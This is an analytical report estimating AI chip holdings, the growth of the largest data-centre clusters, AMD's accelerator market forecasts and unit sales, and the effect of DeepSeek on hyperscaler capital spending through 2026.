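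Google's figure is the most misleading, because Google mainly uses its own chips. The study cites a rough estimate of more than 4 million TPUs made by the end of 2024. If the average TPU had a quarter of an H100's performance, about as much as the TPU v4, they would amount to a million H100-equivalents, and Google would be first in the table instead of last. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) avoids this problem by dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers, adding industry estimates of Google's TPUs and converting everything to H100-equivalents.

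The table omits OpenAI because it owns very little hardware. It rents from Microsoft, Oracle and others, and at the end of 2024 it was using about 386,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Adding that figure to Microsoft's holding would count many of the same chips twice. A company can also own more chips than its AI laboratory can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Google rents many of its chips to other firms or gives them to other parts of the company, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use them.

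There are estimates of how much computing power five developers were using by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's site data show how much of it could have been in one place.

| Developer | Used in December 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent range | Largest site around that time (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 370,000, shared with Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 210,000 |
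| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 470,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 410,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 280,000 |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 30 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates all vendors had sold by then. SpaceXAI used the least computing power of the five, but nearly half of it was at one site and most of the rest was at a second, Colossus 2. OpenAI's largest site held at most a fifth of its total. Concentrating its computing power is how SpaceXAI, a relatively small company, could have the largest cluster in 2024.

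### The record after Colossus

Other companies soon overtook xAI. The table compares the size of the record-holding sites in Epoch AI's data with a projection that starts from Colossus's 200,000 H100e in March 2025 and grows at the study's rate of 2.5 times a year.

| Date | Largest site | Estimated H100e | At 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 270,000 |
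| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 350,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 420,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | 500,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 530,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 620,000 |
| July 2026, projected | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | 680,000 |

The record stayed close to the trend for a year and then rose above it. Pilz and colleagues projected 500,000 H100e for June 2026, which was below the trend because they rounded heavily and in effect counted the 15 months from March 2025 as one year. The growth rate they found for company systems, 2.7 times a year, would have predicted the record better. It gives 680,000 H100e for late May 2026, within about 10 percent of Prometheus.

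The comparison is slightly inexact because Pilz and colleagues looked for single systems on one campus, while Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. When its researchers varied the inputs to allow for errors in size and date, their estimates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, so growth may not have sped up.

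By November 2026 the largest site by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, part of Amazon's Project Rainier for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power capacity for its computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. About one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order of the three could easily be different. Colossus 2 probably has more computing power than New Carlisle despite drawing less electricity, because its Nvidia chips are more efficient.

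New Carlisle needs about 1.24 gigawatts, including cooling. When Pilz and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had publicly reported a campus above 1 gigawatt. Their trend, in which the power needs of the largest clusters double every year, gives 0.96 gigawatts for November 2026. Power supply had not yet held back the largest sites, although Pilz and colleagues expected it to become the main limit.

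"Trends in AI Supercomputers" projects a single system in 2030 with 2 million chips and $200 billion of hardware, needing 9 gigawatts of power. According to the paper, the industry could supply the chips, which would be 1 to 27 percent of that year's production, and probably the money. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses, so the paper suggests that companies would spread training over several sites instead.

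Growth will probably be uneven over the next two years. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the 2.5-times trend would catch up with the record early in 2027. It expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, well above the trend's 2.7 million. Projections for single sites can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* correctly predicted that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 but gave it 1.4 million H100e, about a quarter more than the later projection for July.

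### SpaceX's plan for 2027

The largest expansion plan is from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI. Its computing capacity grew from 400 megawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later, according to Bavto (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives 1.7 gigawatts for 30 September 2026.

SpaceX raised its targets within months. In August it expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Musk said the figure a year later would be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. Fortune (2026) also reported a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts for the end of 2027, but that was for power and cooling, which SpaceX builds ahead of the chips. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reported that by late November SpaceX planned to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end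 of 2026 to more than 13 a year later.

Even the starting point of 3 gigawatts by December is ambitious, because SpaceX would have to add 1.3 gigawatts in three months, as much as it added in the previous fifteen. It would then have to add 10 gigawatts in a year, which is almost ten times its average monthly pace over those fifteen months.

Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think the plan is possible. They counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity in all. They report that SpaceX is putting up each new building near Memphis in four or five months, so a site it starts in mid-2027 could still count toward the plan. But the capacity already under construction would bring SpaceX to only about 5.3 gigawatts, and the rest depends on buildings it had not yet started.

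SpaceX would also need enough chips. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* covers the smaller target from August. Two million GPUs would already be more than a third of those in the racks that the investment bank Nomura expects Nvidia to ship in 2027. SpaceX looks unlikely to reach 13 gigawatts on time, though 5 or 6 gigawatts would still be at least three times what it had in September.

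Pilz and colleagues projected 9 gigawatts for a single system in 2030, so their figure is not comparable with SpaceX's 13 gigawatts, which would include both Colossus sites, its Starbase rocket campus in Texas and others. SpaceX also rents out much of its capacity. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, and a deal with Google covers about 110,000 GPUs until June 2029.

### Why shipments and clusters grow at different rates

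The link between total shipments and the largest cluster is simple arithmetic:

largest cluster = all computing power installed × the share of it in that cluster

If the total AI computing power sold grew 2.5 times in a year and the largest cluster grew 3.3 times, the cluster's share of the total would rise by about a third. In March 2026 New Carlisle had 690,000 H100e, or 3.4 percent of the total sold by the end of 2025. Because that share is so small, one company can set a new record for cluster size without any change in the market. The first 100,000 GPUs in Colossus were less than 4 percent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia shipped in 2024, yet they quadrupled the size of the largest publicly documented cluster.

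The size of the largest cluster depends on how much power one company can get in one place and whether it wants its chips together, while total shipments depend on what all buyers can afford and how many chips TSMC can package. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running models for users, which many separate sites can do. Training needs fast links between chips, but not always a single site. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

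Counting sites separately can hide a large cluster. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* treats Google's campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, as one cluster, including those across the river in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI lists three sites there separately and projects a total of about 380,000 H100e across them for June 2026. Together they would be half the size of Prometheus, while the largest alone would be about a fifth of its size.

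## AMD's forecasts of the accelerator market

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in data-centre GPUs, has published forecasts of annual sales for the whole AI accelerator market since June 2023. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, restates the figure at product launches and investor events. AMD calls it the total addressable market, meaning the revenue that all sellers together could earn.

| Announced | Forecast | Starting point | Implied growth per year | What it covers |
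|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | $30 billion in 2023 | 50 percent | AI accelerators |
| December 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | $45 billion in 2023 | 73 percent | AI accelerators |
| Late 2024 | $500 billion in 2028 | $45 billion in 2023 | 62 percent | AI accelerators |
| November 2025 | $1 trillion in 2030 | $200 billion in 2025 | 38 percent | Accelerators, CPUs and networking |
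| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion in 2030 | $200 billion in 2025 | 48 percent | AI accelerators |

AMD's headline market forecast has risen more than ninefold in three years, but only two of the four increases clearly reflect higher expectations. Later target years and a wider definition of the market can explain the other two.

### Where each increase came from

At the June 2023 event, Su predicted that the market would grow 50 percent a year (insideHPC, *AMD announces data center EPYCs*, 2023). BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported the same forecast as a fivefold rise to more than $150 billion. Six months later, AMD raised the forecast to $400 billion (Wccftech, *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*, 2023). Both forecasts covered the same category in 2027, so the whole $250 billion increase came from higher expectations for that market. About $75 billion of it came from raising the 2023 starting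 figure to $45 billion, which would grow to $225 billion at the original fivefold rate. The other $175 billion came from faster predicted growth. AMD was right to raise the starting figure, because Nvidia alone had $38.9 billion of compute revenue in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2023.

Su forecast a $500 billion market on AMD's earnings call for the third quarter of 2024, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's Dr Lisa Su predicts AI GPU market will grow*. This was not a real increase over the $400 billion forecast, because it was for 2028 instead of 2027. A market that reached $400 billion in 2027 and kept growing at 70 percent would have reached $680 billion in 2028. AMD must therefore have expected either a smaller market in 2027, about $309 billion if it grew at a constant annual rate, or a slowdown to 25 percent growth in 2028. In June 2025 AMD (2025) changed the forecast to "exceeding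 $500 billion" without giving a new number.

The $1 trillion forecast of November 2025 was for two years later than the $500 billion forecast and included more products, so the two can't be compared directly. CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* (2025) noted that the $500 billion had covered only accelerators. According to The Next Platform's *AMD* (2025), the new figure included CPUs, GPUs with their memory, data-processing units (chips that handle network traffic) and some networking. It counted the chips but not the finished systems.

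AMD's headline forecast doubled from $500 billion to $1 trillion, but the underlying forecast for accelerators hardly changed. Longport gave the starting point as about $200 billion in 2025, which implies growth of 38 percent a year. At that rate, $500 billion would grow to $952 billion in two years. CPUs could account for the remaining $48 billion. AMD expected sales of CPUs for AI servers alone to reach around $30 billion in 2030, and other server CPUs and networking would add to that.

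AMD substantially raised its forecast in July 2026. AMD (2026) put accelerators at about $1.4 trillion in 2030 and data-centre CPUs at about $220 billion. The combined $1.62 trillion is over 60 percent more than the round $1 trillion AMD had forecast for the same year eight months earlier, even though the earlier figure also included networking. AMD's slides also show a $2 trillion total, but it includes chips for PCs and embedded devices, so it is not comparable with either figure. GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030* compared the $1.4 trillion with Su's earlier $500 billion, which was for 2028. If the accelerator market grew at a constant annual rate, the new forecast would put it at about $643 billion in 2028, 29 percent more than Su's figure.

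### The forecasts against sales in 2025 and 2026

AMD published only a start and an end point for each forecast. The next table fills in the years between by assuming the same percentage growth every year. The Next Platform reported that Su expected faster growth in the early years, so AMD may have expected somewhat higher figures for 2025 and 2026 than the table shows.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
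|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $67 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| December 2023 | $134 billion | $232 billion | $400 billion |
| Late 2024 | $118 billion | $191 billion | $309 billion |
| November 2025, wider market | $200 billion | $276 billion | $381 billion |
| July 2026 | $200 billion | $295 billion | $436 billion |

Accelerator sales in 2025 were at least $170 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue was $111.0 billion from February to October, or $37 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI. Its sales were rising, so it is cautious to assume a fourth quarter at that average, which gives $148 billion for the year. Broadcom earned about $13 billion from custom accelerators, mostly Google's TPUs. The Next Platform estimated AMD's GPU sales at $6.2 billion. Amazon's Trainium2 chips add about $4 billion if valued at their cost to Amazon, roughly $4,000 each. The total is about $172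 billion excluding Chinese chips, which makes AMD's estimate of about $200 billion for the year plausible.

The market therefore passed AMD's first forecast for 2027 two years early. Sales in 2025 were at least 2.6 times what the June 2023 forecast implied for that year. They were also nearly 30 percent above what the December 2023 forecast implied and 46 percent above what the late 2024 forecast implied.

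Accelerator sales in a single quarter of 2026 were an estimated $100 billion, about as much as AMD's June 2023 forecast implied for the whole year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from August to October was $107.6 billion, of which computing products brought in $86 to $91 billion if they made up their usual 80 to 85 percent. Broadcom's roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter would add nearly $10 billion at the TPU v7's price of about $12,000, and AMD would add a few billion more.

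Sales of $100 billion a quarter amount to $400 billion a year, which is what AMD forecast in December 2023 for 2027. The 2026 total will probably be lower, because sales grew during the year. But the forecast would turn out much too high only if the market stopped growing.

Dollar totals also understate the growth of custom accelerators, because TPUs cost much less than Nvidia's GPUs for the same computing power.

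### Does AMD's interest in a large market matter?

PC Gamer objected that the companies predicting AI growth are often those that stand to gain from it. A large forecast can help AMD by supporting its share price and giving suppliers a reason to expand.

AMD's accelerator forecasts have so far been too low, and at least one outside forecast was much lower. In October 2023, The Next Platform used the research firm IDC's projections of server spending to estimate that sales of complete AI systems would grow from almost $50 billion in 2023 to almost $100 billion in 2027. Those totals include more than accelerators, so the implied accelerator sales were well below even AMD's first forecast. Morningstar, which also sells no chips, expected far too little growth from Nvidia. AMD may have had better information because it discusses purchases with the largest buyers years ahead.

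AMD's interest may have had more effect on how it presented the forecasts. In 2024 and again in 2025, it moved the target year later, which produces a bigger headline number even if expected growth hasn't increased. Su also described the series inaccurately. In November 2025 she recalled starting at $300 billion, then moving to $400 billion and $500 billion, and said AMD had been "closer to right than wrong". The first forecast was $150 billion, and it was the least accurate of the series.

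AMD's record so far is only weak evidence for its 2030 forecast, because a forecaster who was too low during a boom can be too high when growth slows. From an annual rate of $400 billion in late 2026, the market would have to grow about 37 percent a year to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030. That is slower than its recent growth, but each year would add more dollars than the last. Su said in July 2026 that a market forecast probably won't be right, according to GamesBeat.

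AMD's GPUs made up only about 3 percent of the $200 billion market in 2025, so even a large market may not bring the company large sales.

### How many GPUs AMD sold

AMD sells its AI accelerators under the name Instinct. It reports their revenue together with that of server CPUs and does not regularly publish the split, so outsiders have to estimate Instinct revenue before they can estimate the number of chips. The best evidence is AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. AMD had been cautious about that year. In December 2023, its CEO, Lisa Su, said the company had reserved supply worth "well above" $2 billion for 2024, Asia Financial reported.

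Epoch AI divides the $5 billion among the year's quarters using AMD's comments, such as Su's disclosure that revenue from the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. It then converts each quarter's revenue into a number of chips by the same method as for Nvidia, using these prices.

| Model | Released | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| MI300A | January 2023 | $6,000 to $7,500 |
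| MI300X | December 2023 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| MI325X | October 2024 | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| MI350X | June 2025 | $22,000 to $25,000 |
| MI355X | June 2025 | $25,000 to $30,000 |

A simplified version for 2024 treats almost everything as MI300X sales. The main exception is El Capitan, an American government supercomputer with about 44,500 MI300As, which would have cost around $300 million. At the middle of the MI300X's price range:

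($5.0 billion − $0.3 billion) ÷ $12,500 + 44,500 = about 420,000 GPUs

At $15,000 per MI300X, the estimated total falls to about 360,000 chips, and at $10,000 it rises to about 515,000. The lower price may be more accurate for the biggest orders, since Microsoft reportedly paid around $10,000 per chip. The central estimate is 11 percent of the 3.84 million flagship chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia shipped in 2024. AMD's accelerator revenue was only about 5 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue because its chips were cheaper.

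### The weak start to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue then fell from about $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to between $1.3 and $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and to between $0.8 and $1.3 billion in the second.

In April 2025, new American export rules stopped sales of the MI308, AMD's chip for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge. But the rules came after the first quarter, so they cannot explain the first drop. The other cause was weak demand for the MI325X, which was essentially an MI300X with more memory. It was comparable to Nvidia's H200, but by the time it reached customers, they could already buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

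The MI350 series brought Instinct revenue back to between $1.7 and $2.4 billion in the third quarter. Su told analysts on AMD's earnings call that total data-centre revenue had reached a record $4.3 billion. The number of GPUs shipped probably did not recover as quickly, because an MI350X or MI355X cost about twice as much as an MI300X. AMD shipped about 114,000 GPUs that quarter if Instinct revenue was $2.05 billion, 60 percent of it came from the new series at an average price of $25,500, and older chips averaged $12,500. At that same price for older chips, AMD would have shipped 144,000 GPUs in the last quarter of 2024, when Instinct revenue was lower.

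The Next Platform's figure of $6.2 billion for 2025 may be slightly too low. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the first three quarters add up to $4.6 billion, so a fourth quarter equal to the third would bring the year to about $6.7 billion. By either figure, AMD grew more slowly than Nvidia in 2025.

### The MI400 series and 2027

AMD's next accelerator, the MI455X, is part of its MI400 series and comes in a 72-GPU rack called Helios. AMD (2025) said in November 2025 that Helios would arrive in the third quarter of 2026, and it met that date. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD began shipping MI455Xs in volume that quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running.

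The new chip will make AMD's unit counts harder to compare with earlier ones. AMD lists its peak 8-bit performance as 20,000 trillion operations per second, about ten times that of an H100, so one Helios rack equals roughly 730 H100e. But AMD measured only 20,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers on a chip with a listed peak of 40,000 trillion. Estimating unit counts by dividing revenue by price will also be harder, because Epoch AI's price list ends with the MI355X and AMD now sells GPUs in racks that also contain its CPUs and networking chips.

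AMD's data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97 percent from a year earlier. CPUs accounted for much of the growth. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) attributed their renewed popularity to AI agents, which need CPUs as well as accelerators. AMD expected accelerator revenue to overtake server CPU revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Accelerators therefore probably brought in under $4.25 billion, half of the third-quarter total.

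AMD expects total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter. If its PC, gaming and embedded businesses bring in $4.8 billion again, the data-centre business would bring in about $12.2 billion, more than half of it from accelerators. AMD's accelerator revenue in that quarter would then be about as much as in all of 2025.

AMD expects total revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027. A year earlier, its target was growth of more than 35 percent a year over three to five years. It expects server CPU revenue to double and accelerator revenue to grow faster than it predicted in August. Kovar also reported that an analyst asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027, nearly twice SpaceX's entire computing capacity in September 2026. Su replied that AMD knew which data centres the GPUs would go to.

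AMD may still struggle to meet demand. Su said the company had secured wafers, packaging and memory for much higher output, but according to Eastmoney's account of the same call, management also acknowledged that demand exceeded supply.

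## DeepSeek and the spending plans of the largest buyers

Sales forecasts from AMD and Nvidia depend on what a few very large customers plan to buy. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft regularly tell investors how much capital expenditure, or capex, to expect. Capex is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, which for these four are mainly data centres and the equipment inside them. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

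Capex guidance is a useful forecast of chip demand because the companies that issue it also control the spending, and they have often signed the contracts already. But the guidance is in dollars, and much of the money goes to things other than chips.

### How much of the money reaches chip vendors

Alphabet publishes a rough breakdown. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centres. If the rest of an H100 server adds 38 percent to the cost of its GPUs, the GPUs make up about 72 percent of the server's price:

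0.65 × 0.72 = 0.47

At most about 47 percent of such spending therefore reaches the companies that sell accelerators. The true share is lower, because this calculation counts networking equipment and ordinary servers as AI servers. Amazon's share is lower still, because its capex also pays for warehouses. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter, which lowers Amazon's maximum to about 30 percent.

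If Meta and Microsoft divide their spending as Alphabet does, the four companies bought at most about $86 billion of accelerators in the quarter. Sales to all buyers were around $100 billion.

Changes in price also weaken the link between capex and chip numbers. The investor Tunguz cites a June 2026 report that contract prices for HBM3e, a type of high-bandwidth memory, had risen 20 percent, so some of an increase in capex may go to higher prices rather than more chips. Buyers that switch from Nvidia's GPUs to cheaper custom chips get more chips for the same money.

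### The DeepSeek sell-off

In January 2025 many investors suddenly doubted that the four companies would carry out their plans. The cause was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that Liang Wenfeng, the former head of a hedge fund, had founded in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that it described as comparable to the leading American ones. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training it on H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed for China:

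2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 chips, about 1 percent as many as Colossus. With that many chips, the training would have taken about 57 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price. Buying the chips would have cost about $63 million at Epoch AI's central price of $30,700 for a Hopper chip in 2023. DeepSeek also said that its figure left out earlier research and test runs. The $5.6 million is therefore a plausible cost for one training run, but much too low as the cost of developing the model. According to J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Is the DeepSeek drama a gamechanger for the AI trade?* (2025), the final run for Meta's latest Llama model had cost ten times as much. That comparison is fairer because both figures cover only a final run.

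The stock market reacted a month later. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It matched OpenAI's best public model of that kind. Many people thought R1 had cost $5.6 million, but DeepSeek had published that figure for V3. On 24 January a blogger, Jeffrey Emanuel, posted a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia's shares, partly because of DeepSeek. Well-known investors passed it on to millions of followers, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*.

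Nvidia's and Broadcom's shares each fell 17 percent on Monday 27 January. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion of market value, more than twice the previous record one-day loss for any American company, NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported.

Analysts disagreed about what would follow. TechCrunch's *DeepSeek ‘punctures’ tech spending plans, and what analysts are saying* (2025) quoted the investment bank Jefferies, which thought pressure to justify ever larger budgets could slow the growth of data-centre revenue. TipRanks reported that Barclays said the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI appeared "misguided". J.P. Morgan Wealth Management described a bad case in which the largest cloud companies' capex would be about 24 percent lower in 2027, but did not expect it to happen. Analysts at Cantor recommended buying Nvidia's shares because they thought progress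 in AI would increase the industry's demand for computing power.

### Does efficiency reduce demand for chips?

The pessimists' argument starts from a simple identity:

computing power needed = number of tasks × computing power per task

DeepSeek had reduced the second term. If the number of tasks stays the same, the total must fall, and buyers need fewer chips.

Some analysts questioned the size of DeepSeek's gain. Citi doubted that the company had managed without advanced GPUs. Bernstein supposed a tenfold saving for the sake of argument, but pointed out that the cost of training leading models was already rising about tenfold each year. On those numbers, DeepSeek's methods would offset about one year of growth. Developers could also spend the saving on training a better model, and would then buy just as many chips.

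The assumption that the number of tasks is fixed met more opposition. Fortune reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the news with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. The investment firm Raymond James likewise expected that cheaper AI would be used more widely and so would need more computing power overall.

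Jevons's result does not hold for every product. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) explains that demand must respond strongly to price, and doubts that demand for AI would. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in use when the price falls by 1 percent. If efficiency improves by a factor of *k*, sellers pass on the whole saving and the elasticity *e* stays constant, the computing power needed changes by a factor of *k* to the power (*e* − 1). This is the outcome for a tenfold gain in efficiency:

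| Elasticity | Use of AI | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | One tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | About a third |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The pessimists' argument holds only if the price elasticity of demand for AI is well below 1, while Nadella's reply requires it to be above 1. To decide between them, researchers would have to measure how much total use rises when the price of a given quality of AI falls. Chip sales alone cannot settle the question because they also depend on model quality and investor funding.

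### The evidence from prices and usage

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. Several companies often sell the same model there, so the researchers could observe what happened when one of them changed its price. They found an elasticity just above 1. A buyer can easily switch to another seller of the same model, so demand for AI as a whole probably responds less than that. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the Jevons paradox was unlikely to operate in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found that overall demand responded weakly to price, although use of some very cheap models had soared. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.)

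Over two years, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000, according to Demirer and colleagues, but the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025 because they moved to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents' average use also rose, from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. The same paper finds no clear effect of a model's price on tokens per request, so lower prices may not be the cause. More capable models attract more complex work, which may explain the increase.

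In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and credited gains in efficiency (Willison, 2026). OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold during a discount period that ended in mid-August. But most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other laboratories, so much of the increase was probably due to customers switching. Use was even higher after the discounts ended, mostly because of a few very large customers.

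These studies are evidence against the assumption that the number of tasks is fixed, but they only partly support Nadella's view. With an elasticity near 1, efficiency gains alone would leave demand for chips roughly unchanged. The growth in demand since 2025 more likely came from better models and the longer tasks people gave them.

### What the buyers did next

The companies' spending plans were already rising before the sell-off. On Friday 24 January, after R1's release, Meta said it would spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, almost $10 billion more than the market expected, according to UBS's *Brace for tech volatility amid DeepSeek concerns*. The investment firm Deepwater reported that within about two weeks all four companies had issued guidance above what investors had expected before DeepSeek. State Street Global Advisors (2025) put their combined plans at over $320 billion, up from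 $246 billion spent in 2024.

The table's 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald. The 2025 figures combine State Street's total with the company figures in DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, and the amount for Amazon and Alphabet is the total minus those company figures.

| Buyer | First guidance for 2025 | For 2026, in January | In July | In October | Spent, July to September 2026 |
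|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $175 billion with Alphabet | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | See Amazon | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | Up to $65 billion | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | About $80 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | About $45 billion |
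| Total | Over $320 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | Over $210 billion |

The first guidance for 2025 was much too low. Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that the four spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than a third of what they had planned for the whole year. Four quarters at that rate would come to $457 billion, though the actual total was probably lower because spending was rising. In September 2025, the hedge fund manager Harris Kupperman already estimated that the largest cloud companies could spend $400 billion on data centres that year, Fortune reported.

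Spending plans for 2026 then rose by at least $80 billion between January and July. Alphabet raised its range twice. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* reported a $15 billion increase in July, so the range had been $180–190 billion just before. The October total is about three times what the companies spent in 2024.

Spending could still fall short of the companies' plans in the last quarter of 2026. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September and would have to spend another $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41 percent more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its range. Alphabet would have to increase its quarterly spending by at least 23 percent. The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably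 spend a trillion dollars.

### The cancelled leases

A few weeks after the sell-off, the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases on some American data centres. Nadella added to the worry that February when he suggested in an interview that the industry was heading for an "overbuild" (Mizuho, 2025). Investors could reasonably see the cancelled leases and his remark as the first sign of the cuts that Barclays had thought possible.

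Microsoft did not reduce its total spending afterwards. Its guidance for 2026 is more than double the $80 billion it had planned for its fiscal year to June 2025, and Tunguz cites a report that it opened 88 data centres in the fiscal year to June 2026. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. A company with hundreds of sites can drop some leases while it expands elsewhere, so cancellations are weak evidence about demand unless total spending also falls.

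### What remains of the scare

The rise in spending refutes the prediction that DeepSeek's efficiency would soon lead the largest buyers to buy fewer chips. J.P. Morgan's bad case for 2027 also looks unlikely now. If the bank meant a fall of 24 percent from the 2025 plans, capex would have to drop to about $243 billion, a third of the 2026 guidance. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026 nearly equalled its data-centre revenue for the whole fiscal year that ended in the week of the sell-off.

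The increase does not prove that efficiency raises demand, because nobody knows how much the companies would have spent if AI had stayed expensive. It also does not show whether the spending will be profitable. The Kent Clark Center argued in 2025 that DeepSeek pointed to a more competitive market, with lower profits for the American companies whose share prices were based on high profits. Jefferies made a similar argument in July 2026, when it projected capex of $695 billion for 2026 and $870 billion for 2027 but warned of "massive capital destruction" as cheap Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gained users. Jefferies' concern had shifted from falling purchases to poor returns, which are more costly when capex is higher.

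### How the buyers pay

Until recently the four companies could easily pay for their data centres out of their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell 70 percent to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and the cost of TPU systems it was preparing to sell.

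Some obligations do not appear in capex until later, if at all. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, so other investors will put up about $33 billion of the expected $41 billion cost. Meta will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, between four and five times its capex for 2026, plus $152 billion of obligations such as leases that have not begun. These contracts make Alphabet's demand more predictable but would also make it slow to cut back if its customers bought less. Totals that include more of these arrangements are higher. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data firm FactSet of nearly $800 billion for 2026, counting finance leases and customers' prepayments.

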